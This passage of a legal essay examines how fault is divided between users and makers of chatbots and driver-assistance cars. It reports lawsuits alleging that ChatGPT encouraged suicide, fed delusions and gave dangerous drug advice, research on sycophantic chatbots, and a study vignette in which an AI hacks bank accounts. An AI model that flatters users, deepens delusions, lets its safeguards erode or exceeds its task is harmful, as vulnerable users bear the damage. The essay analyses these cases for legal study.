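The terms forbid a use without warning users why it is dangerous. A prohibition on asking about self-harm might lead a reader to expect ChatGPT to refuse to answer. To protect himself, he would need to know that the safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows longer, which the prohibition doesn't mention. Ford's manual had a similar gap about stopped cars.

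The case for misuse looks stronger, because Adam broke the rules if he asked what the complaint says he asked. But a company that bans a use has clearly foreseen it, and OpenAI's guidelines had listed self-harm as a category of request since 2022. The breach could still count towards comparative fault. Jurors would then ask whether a careful 16-year-old with Adam's knowledge and experience would have kept to the terms, and a teenager in a suicidal crisis is very unlikely to check them.

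Under the protective-duty rule, the user's breach might not count against them at all. A hospital could not admit a suicidal patient, have her sign a promise not to hurt herself and then use the broken promise as a defense. The analogy holds only if the company had a duty to protect the user, and *Nally* makes that uncertain in California.

The consent rule gives parents a job they can do only if they know that their child uses the product and what it may do to him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother said she would have kept her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, off a chatbot app if its makers had warned her of the dangers. Federal judge Anne Conway let her failure-to-warn claim proceed.

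### Other chatbot lawsuits

*Garcia* produced one of the few rulings on a chatbot maker's liability. Sewell's mother alleged that personalised chats with a *Game of Thrones* character had contributed to his suicide. The company argued that a chatbot is a service and that its words are protected speech. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned design defects, but not so far as they concerned the ideas it expressed. The ruling came in 2025, before any trial, so the facts were still only allegations. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, and no jury considered whether a 14-year-old should bear any share of the blame.

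In the following suits against OpenAI, what ChatGPT did to the user is also only alleged. The suits differ in how the user became impaired, if he was impaired at all.

The user's choice was clearest in the case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian who died of an overdose in 2025. SFGate reported in January 2026 that he had asked ChatGPT about recreational drugs for about 18 months, and that it refused at first but later gave him advice. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, has since sued OpenAI. The rule for drunk people would hold Nelson to the standard of a sober adult, who would not have taken the drugs. That makes his share large, but a maker whose chatbot answers questions about how much of a drug is safe also takes on some of the risk of wrong answers, because drug users are the people who ask.

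Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Courts judge a physically ill person by what a careful person with that illness would do. OpenAI could argue that a careful person with epilepsy would ask a doctor before reducing her medicine. Her parents could reply that an official-looking schedule from a capable system would persuade a careful person that she didn't need to. The dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to rely on ChatGPT, not about her mental capacity, unless seizures or the medicine had affected her judgement.

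A Florida pastor's suit involves no reported impairment. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A court would therefore have to decide only whether he was careless to trust the advice. His case is a useful baseline because, if jurors would excuse an unimpaired user for trusting ChatGPT, it is hard to see why they should blame an impaired user more.

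Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports the case of a man whose bipolar disorder predated his use of the chatbot. He told ChatGPT about his delusions, and he alleges that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He did not choose his illness, and the company did not cause it. His share of the blame would depend largely on whether the court is lenient to mentally ill claimants and whether he could have recognised that he was getting worse.

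Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT caused their impairment. Tech Justice Law (2026), which sues technology companies, announced three new cases in October. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversations made them psychotic. The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

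If Hill and Works can prove their allegations, the maker would find it hard to use their impairment against them, since its own product would have caused it. The ordinary standard for mentally ill adults would be especially harsh here. The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving that the product caused their impairment, because an illness that appears during months of chatting may have been developing anyway.

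Two lawsuits involving Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, could put both standards for mental illness before the courts. Her estate sued in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had turned his delusions into a world of conspiracies against him, according to Courthouse News. His estate sued in federal court, where OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case while the state one went ahead. He refused on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). The ruling was procedural, and neither court has decided who was at fault.

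In a case over his mother's death, the ordinary rule would hold Soelberg to the standard of a sane adult, and killing her falls as far below that standard as conduct can. In a case over his own death, a lenient court could consider what he was capable of in his condition. He could therefore bear most of the fault for her death and little for his own, despite having the same delusions in both cases. This difference is defensible if the strict rule is meant to make him pay his victim, but it makes less sense if the rule lets OpenAI pay her estate less.

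The family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is citing the user's condition to argue that the maker is liable. Vandana Joshi's suit, filed in May 2026, accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person who is unfit to have it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, and that the company could have suspended his account. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under negligent entrustment, the more obviously unfit the user is, the more blame belongs to the company that kept serving him, provided that it knew or should have known he was unfit.

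A court can sometimes act on that idea before there is a loss to divide. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

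Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can prove that a company misled the public without showing that any particular user was careful, so the terms of use and users' lapses should matter much less in these cases than in *Raine*.

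## Whether the system helped cause the user's lapse

Some drivers can say that the system caused their lapse by lulling them into looking away, just as some chatbot users blame ChatGPT for their psychosis. If the drivers are right, the user's fault and the system's are not independent, and a calculation that assumes they are will favour the maker.

Suppose a driver-assistance system misses a serious hazard on one trip in every 1,000, and the driver crashes if she isn't watching at that moment. She looks away 2% of the time when she steers and 5% of the time when the system steers. Over a million trips, the system misses 1,000 hazards, and 50 of them end in a crash. Each crash required both the missed hazard and the lapse, so the Shapley method would give each side half the blame. But only 20 of the 50 lapses would have happened if she had been steering. If we blame the maker alone for the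 other 30 crashes and split the blame for the 20 equally, the maker's share rises from 50% to 80%.

The higher figure assumes the driver bears no blame for a lapse the system encouraged, which is too generous if she knew she was supposed to watch the road and could have done so. A fair share probably lies between the two figures, depending on how strongly the system draws her attention away.

### Why supervising is harder than driving

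In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot closely watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens there. A motorway trip with driver assistance is that kind of task, because the car does the driving while the person waits for a rare failure.

Steering also helps keep a driver's eyes in the right place. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, explains that a driver's gaze normally guides the hands, and this link breaks when the car steers itself. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people drove less steadily after taking over from automatic steering.

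Trust grows because most trips go well. If a system fails on one trip in 1,000, a person who has made 200 trips has an 82% chance of never having seen it fail. The interviews with Tesla owners in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* fit this pattern. Owners described growing complacent with Autopilot, to the point of working on a laptop or covering 44 miles without looking up. They did not describe this with FSD Beta, a test version of Tesla's more ambitious system, possibly because it made enough mistakes to keep them watching.

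A system's name can raise drivers' expectations before their first trip. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas Tesla's competitors mostly use words such as "assist" or "team". In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which it found misleading (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). Neither finding shows that a particular driver was misled, and McGee knew that his car was not self-driving.

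### The Autopilot investigation and recall

In June 2022 NHTSA stepped up an inquiry into whether Autopilot was undermining drivers' supervision of the car. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car slid off a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident.

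Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could see how the driver responded, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

Those drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged. The car then checked attention mainly by measuring slight turning force on the wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its own steering if they persisted, while rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on attention with a system that did so much of the driving. It said the resulting gap between drivers' expectations and the car's abilities had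 led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

The investigators' findings are strong evidence that Tesla's safeguard failed to catch drivers' lapses, but weaker evidence that Autopilot caused them. The investigators studied crashes with Autopilot on and did not compare them with similar crashes in which people were steering without it. Drivers also hit plainly visible trucks when they are using no automation.

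In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars to change Autopilot's warnings by software update, conceding that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do the least it could.

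By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention. The recall is further evidence that Tesla could foresee inattentive drivers.

### Drivers watched for a month

To find out whether a system causes lapses, researchers need to compare how the same people drive with and without it. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. The car's assistance system steered but required hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when they drove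 unaided. This was true of both people who used it constantly and people who hardly used it. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time with it on.

The volunteers chose when to switch the system on, which complicates the result. Some may have switched it on because they already wanted to answer a message. In that case, the system made the lapse easier but did not prompt it.

Changes over time are harder to explain that way. In an earlier Volvo study, drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month with the system as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually (IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). Cruise control alone leaves the steering to the driver and had a smaller effect, which supports the idea that steering keeps people engaged.

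In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 first-time users of driver assistance as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders to pay attention. If a driver ignored the first, silent message, the car added sounds. If the driver still didn't respond, it slowed down and imposed a strikeout like McGee's.

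| Per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The drivers had learned how long they could look away before the car escalated its reminders. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the system had taught them that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

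This evidence could help either side before a jury, because it shows both that the design shaped drivers' habits and that some drivers deliberately worked around a safeguard. One of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 strikeouts, so some of the tendency depends on the individual driver. The study was also small, and it could not separate the effects of being new to the car from those of being new to Autopilot, because the drivers were new to both.

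Other designs may lead to fewer lapses. In an IIHS survey, owners whose cars let them steer a little without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations (IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). The survey relied on owners' predictions of their own behavior, and buyers of different brands may differ in other ways, but a plaintiff could cite it to argue that a safer design was available.

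The NTSB has already attributed some lapses to a system, concluding that the distraction in both BlueCruise crashes stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It also found that a brief glance at the road reset Ford's distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. In the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's drinking as a separate cause and did not attribute the drinking to the car.

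### Drunk drivers who are asked to take over

A system that relies on the user as its backup works less well when the user is drunk. Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Different Alcohol Levels on Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2018). In a driving simulator, 36 people used a Level 3 system that sometimes asked them to take control, and the study compared a placebo with blood alcohol levels of 0.05% and 0.08%. At 0.08%, people took longer to resume driving and controlled the car's speed and position less well. At 0.05%, the limit in much of Europe, the effects were smaller and appeared on fewer measures.

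The drunk man in the invented case was probably well over 0.08%, so he would presumably have done even worse. Because the researchers supplied the alcohol, the experiment can't show whether automation makes people more willing to drink before a trip. To find that the man drank more because he expected the car to get him home, a court would need evidence of what he believed at the bar, such as messages to friends or a habit of relying on the car to get home after drinking.

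### Accepting wrong advice from text-based AI

A person who checks a chatbot's answers is supervising a system that is usually right. Experiments suggest that people, even experts, do this badly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. The doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult correct advice from a chatbot, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The experiment had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the second group did worse than doctors working alone would have, or only missed out on good advice.

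In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave participants reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could ask a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people who had no chatbot, they were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. So the chatbot's wrong answers led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

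Makers often respond to over-reliance with explanations and warnings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025) tested three remedies, including a disclaimer that told users to check the answer, on 400 people. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

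A disclaimer may therefore protect a company less in a lawsuit than it appears to. If the company knows that most people will read "check important information" and then accept the answer anyway, the warning is weak evidence that a user who did the same was unusually careless. A doctor's position differs from a patient's, because checking advice is part of the doctor's job and the patient may be unable to do it.

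These experiments lasted minutes or hours and used questions with right answers, so they are weak evidence about a person who confides in a chatbot for months. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) comes closer to that situation. In one of its experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right, less willing to make amends, and more trusting of the chatbot. Flattery can therefore weaken a user's judgement and their suspicion of the system at the same time. Several plaintiffs allege that it can also deepen a delusion, but an experiment on ordinary quarrels doesn't establish that much larger claim.

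### Lapses that the system did not cause

People were careless long before automation. US officials estimate that 5.8% of drivers are using a phone at any moment of the day, according to IIHS's *Distracted driving*. Phone users also tend to take other risks. IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026) found that, in free-flowing traffic, people handled their phones more the further they exceeded the speed limit. The Philadelphia driver was speeding and probably looking at her phone, so she might have done both in any car.

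Studies do not all agree on whether drivers pay less attention when using driving assistance. An interview study of Tesla owners cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and assisted driving. In a survey, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79% of respondents said they always watched the road when driving manually, and 62% said they did so when using partial automation.

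It is also unclear whether assistance makes driving more dangerous overall. If automated steering prevented many crashes, it could be worth having even though it caused some lapses. So far, IIHS (2024) has found little evidence in crash records and insurance claims that it prevents crashes, and Harkey compared it to power windows. This could be because the steering does little for safety, or because drivers pay less attention when using it, which cancels out the benefit.

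The clearest counter-example is a crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, in which a Tesla killed a woman in her home after the driver floored the accelerator. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot (The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that he had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and then overrode it. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it failed to turn at the end of the street.

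A system can make a driver stop watching, but it is hard to see how it could make him floor the accelerator. His phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests that he was impatient with the car rather than too trusting of it. But the pedal data do not show why his foot was down. Police reported that he was not drunk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and if he did pass out, he might have pressed the pedal without meaning to. He would then be less to blame, but Tesla would be more to blame only if the car should have detected his condition or refused to accelerate. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, Covering Katy reports. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

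### What would show that a lapse was induced

The best evidence about a particular driver would be a record of how often they looked away with the feature on and with it off, on similar roads and at similar times of day. If the rate was the same, the feature probably did not cause the lapse. If the rate with the feature on began low and rose over months of use, while the rate in manual driving stayed the same, that would suggest the feature did contribute. McGee's 23 strikeouts show that he often ignored Autopilot's reminders, but without a record of his manual driving, they can't show that Autopilot made him inattentive.

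Most of these data, if they exist, belong to the carmaker. It may know when the feature was on and what alerts it gave, and a cabin camera could record where the driver was looking. Tesla can use such records quickly when it wants to. Within four days of the Katy crash, it had published pedal data that pointed away from its software. But when a Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri and killed its driver, Tesla reported to regulators that driver assistance had been engaged and redacted the filing, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*.

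Even carmakers miss many crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly reported only crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that police record. Ford's cars did not transmit airbag deployments at all, and the NTSB found that this limited Ford's ability to identify relevant crashes. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to record when the system was available and in use, which alerts it gave and any faults. Those records would help to reconstruct a crash, but they would not show how the driver behaves without the system.

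Insurers' safe-driving apps record how much people handle their phones on every trip, whichever car they drive. Matching those records with the car's log of when assistance was on would show whether a driver picked up the phone more often when the car was steering. The driver would have to consent to this or a court would have to order it, and many drivers don't use such an app.

Makers can also test their designs on groups of users. When Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in two million cars, it could have sent the new version to a random half first and compared how often drivers in each half looked away. The comparison would have given a jury an estimate of how many lapses the old design caused, but it would not have shown whether the design caused a particular driver's lapse.

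For chatbots, the company's logs are the main record, and they may show whether a user's beliefs changed before or after the chatbot began to agree with him. They rarely show what he was like before he started using it, so family members, doctors and old messages may be better sources for that. Group studies have a similar problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the use.

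## How people and juries divide blame between humans and machines

Comparative fault relies on ordinary people to assign each party a percentage of the blame, so its results depend on how well they judge. Psychologists have studied these judgments by describing invented accidents to volunteers and asking whom they blame. The volunteers usually work alone and hear no arguments from lawyers, so their answers are a rough guide to what a jury would do.

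### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They gave almost 5,000 people stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to watch and step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, the machine is the main driver and the person is the backup. In Toyota's Guardian system, the person drives and the car overrides dangerous mistakes. In most of the studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

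In some stories only the backup made a mistake. The main driver was steering safely past the pedestrian when the backup took over and swerved the wrong way. People blamed the backup, and it made little difference whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories both failed, as in the invented motorway case. The main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. People then blamed the person more than the machine, whichever of them was the main driver.

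A machine also got less blame when it had a human partner. When it was the main driver, its blame rating was 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
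| 4 | 375 | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, chosen to represent the US population | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

The gap appeared every time, but it was about 17 points in two of the studies with online volunteers and under 3 points in the nationally representative sample, which is more like a real jury pool. Converted to shares, that sample's average ratings put about 51% of the blame on the human and 49% on the machine. A bias that small would matter mainly when the user is the claimant in a state that bars recovery at around that share of fault.

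Awad and colleagues expected juries to go easy on carmakers whenever the driver had also made a mistake, which would leave the makers with too little reason to improve their designs. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts "would tend to absolve technology". The researchers suggested that governments set safety standards for shared-control cars. They pointed out that carmakers had largely escaped liability for injuries in crashes until regulation forced them to design for collisions in the 1960s. Court decisions such as *Larsen* also contributed to that change. The Miami jury in *Benavides* did not absolve Tesla, although it put 67% of the fault on the driver.

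### When people blame the machine more

When a machine acts without a human partner, people tend to blame it more than they would blame a person for the same mistake. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found this in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, where they asked 515 people in two studies about mistakes by a human driver or a self-driving car. People blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was hard.

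Judges have a similar tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 531 American judges a case in which a taxi hit a jaywalker who had glanced at her phone. The taxi was either self-driving or driven by a person, and glare from a mirrored building had fooled its sensors or the driver's eyes. The judges learned that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. On average, they put 52% of the fault on the self-driving taxi and 43% on the human driver. Their states have a 51% bar, under which a plaintiff who bears most of the fault recovers nothing. The pedestrian would have won something from 67% of the judges if a machine was driving, but from only 51% if a person was.

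In a second experiment, judges awarded an average of $330,000 for pain and suffering when a self-driving taxi caused the injury and $256,000 when a human driver caused the same injury. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so a few very large awards account for much of the difference.

These results are compatible with those of Awad and colleagues, because nobody was sharing the driving. When a person and a machine share the driving, the evidence conflicts. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study in which people blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver supervising the car. Rachlinski and Wistrich also cite a study of a deadly crash in which people blamed humans more, and a smaller study that found no difference. Telling a court that jurors are biased in either direction would be unwise without first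 checking how closely the experiment resembles the case.

In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user asked an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user as less of a cause, and less to blame, if the story also mentioned a developer that had skipped its safety tests. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A user might therefore seem more to blame in a criminal trial where the developer is absent than in a civil trial where its engineers testify.

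### Drivers who could not have reacted

Most people don't seem to blame drivers less for being less able to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

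Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but those who rated the driver as less able did not assign the driver less responsibility or shift blame to the car or its maker. Participants also treated a driver whose mind had wandered much like one who had chosen to read the news, although automation makes a driver's mind more likely to wander. Distracted drivers got about 10 points more blame than attentive ones, but even attentive drivers got far more blame than the maker.

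People may blame the occupants of driverless cars partly because they expect them to have foreseen the consequences of using one. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable* reports that people in China and South Korea held occupants responsible for accidents for this reason, even though they didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving. This resembles tracing, the idea that a drunk driver is to blame because of the earlier decision to drink. But *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles* found that its 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on makers and governments.

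The order of events also affects blame. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* found that participants blamed the second person more for a death, even though they thought removing the first person's act would have reduced the chance of the death more. Users could therefore receive more blame, since they usually act after the maker has finished its work. This pattern did not consistently hold for the backup drivers in the stories by Awad and colleagues.

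### Why a disliked driver looks like more of a cause

In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) told 174 students about John, who hit another car at a junction while driving home at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. Half read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Spilled oil, a branch covering the stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign also contributed to the crash.

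John's errand could not have affected the collision, since he drove at the same speed in both versions. But when Alicke asked for the primary cause, 49% of the students named John if he was hiding the present, and 79% if he was hiding the cocaine. Among students told that the other driver had run a stop sign, 8 of 29 named John in the present version and 17 of 29 in the cocaine version.

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposed the "culpable control" model, in which people form a quick emotional judgement of those involved and then read the evidence in a way that supports blaming whoever they feel worst about. This affects how much control people think that person had and how much harm they think that person caused.

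A steering defect might make a drunk driver's car swerve too suddenly for even a sober person to react. Jurors who learn about his blood alcohol may still see him as a cause. If they assign him 30% of the blame for a $1 million loss, his family recovers $300,000 less, even though his drinking made no difference to the crash. At 51%, the family would recover nothing in many states. *Causal superseding* describes how one person's wrongdoing can make other people's conduct seem less causal, so the carmaker may also look like less of a cause.

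Alcohol is more likely than cocaine to mislead jurors in this way, because drinking usually does contribute to a drunk driver's crash. A juror who assumes it did will usually be right, and so has little reason to notice a case where it didn't.

Not everyone accepts dislike as the explanation. Elizabeth Gilbert, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment in which people saw a woman named Julia as more of a cause if she had known about a danger. Her knowledge made it easier for them to think of ways she could have prevented the harm. If people judge drunk drivers the same way, jurors might correct themselves when a lawyer shows that the driver could not have prevented the harm. If Alicke is right, the lawyer's evidence also has to overcome the jurors' feelings.

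The same habit can hurt a maker, as Tesla says it did when the *Benavides* jurors heard about the crash data.

### Where the AI's share goes

American courts do not let jurors assign fault to an AI system, but many people want to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

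About 36% of the participants had given the AI some fault in at least one case. The company often did not take on that share. In the manuscript case, three participants began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI, but their final divisions all differed. The last column shows what the company would owe on a $1 million loss under several liability.

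| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | User | Company | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 35% | 55% | $550,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 41% | 47% | $470,000 |
| Gave more to the victim and the user | 25% | 45% | 30% | $300,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where some of the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of all of it going to the company. This happened in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. The figure falls to 27% if we count spreading that share in proportion as fair.

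Spreading the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their blame matches how American courts commonly treat a bankrupt wrongdoer's share. But a product that the company chose to put into use is more like an employee than a bankrupt stranger, and an employer takes on the whole of an employee's share. The experiment is small, and jurors who talked to each other might have corrected some of these answers. It still suggests that people who say "the AI did it" do not always mean that the company should pay.

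### A doctor who disagrees with the AI

In medical cases, an AI system can affect a user's liability without being on trial. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had spotted it. When both had missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they heard the AI's false omission rate, which is how often its all-clear results are wrong. The rate may have helped them judge how hard the bleed was to see, but the lawyers and the judge determine whether jurors hear it.

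A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 participants another case about a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice. The mistake and the injury were the same either way, so participants were giving the radiologist credit for taking care.

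An ignored car alert probably works like the AI's correct finding, showing that the danger was detectable and that the user had a chance to act. But there is a drawback if users learn that disagreeing with a machine is legally dangerous. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes a researcher who worries about the anxiety and discomfort that follow-up tests cause patients. A radiologist who fears being sued might order such tests whenever the AI flags something, even when it is wrong.

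### Percentages near a threshold

In states that bar claimants above a certain share of fault from recovering damages, jurors may choose a percentage that keeps the claimant under the limit. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared nearly 1,000 negligence verdicts. Juries in states with a bar were substantially less likely than juries in pure comparative fault states to find a claimant more than 50% at fault. Best and Donohue concluded that jurors were manipulating the figures. Another explanation is that people who were mostly to blame are less likely to sue where they would recover nothing.

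In the last part of an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a calculator showed participants what each division of fault would make the parties pay. Only 10 of the 258 answers given under a rule with a threshold moved across it, while 3 of 131 made a comparable shift in the group whose rules had no threshold. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised a company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming a promise that was not in the case. None of the participants who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money.

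Most people seem to answer honestly, at least about strangers in a short story. Real jurors may be more tempted not to after two weeks in a room with an injured claimant. Jurors also tend to prefer multiples of ten, so a user in a state with a 50% bar could recover nothing because the jury settled on a round number.

### Ways to guide jurors

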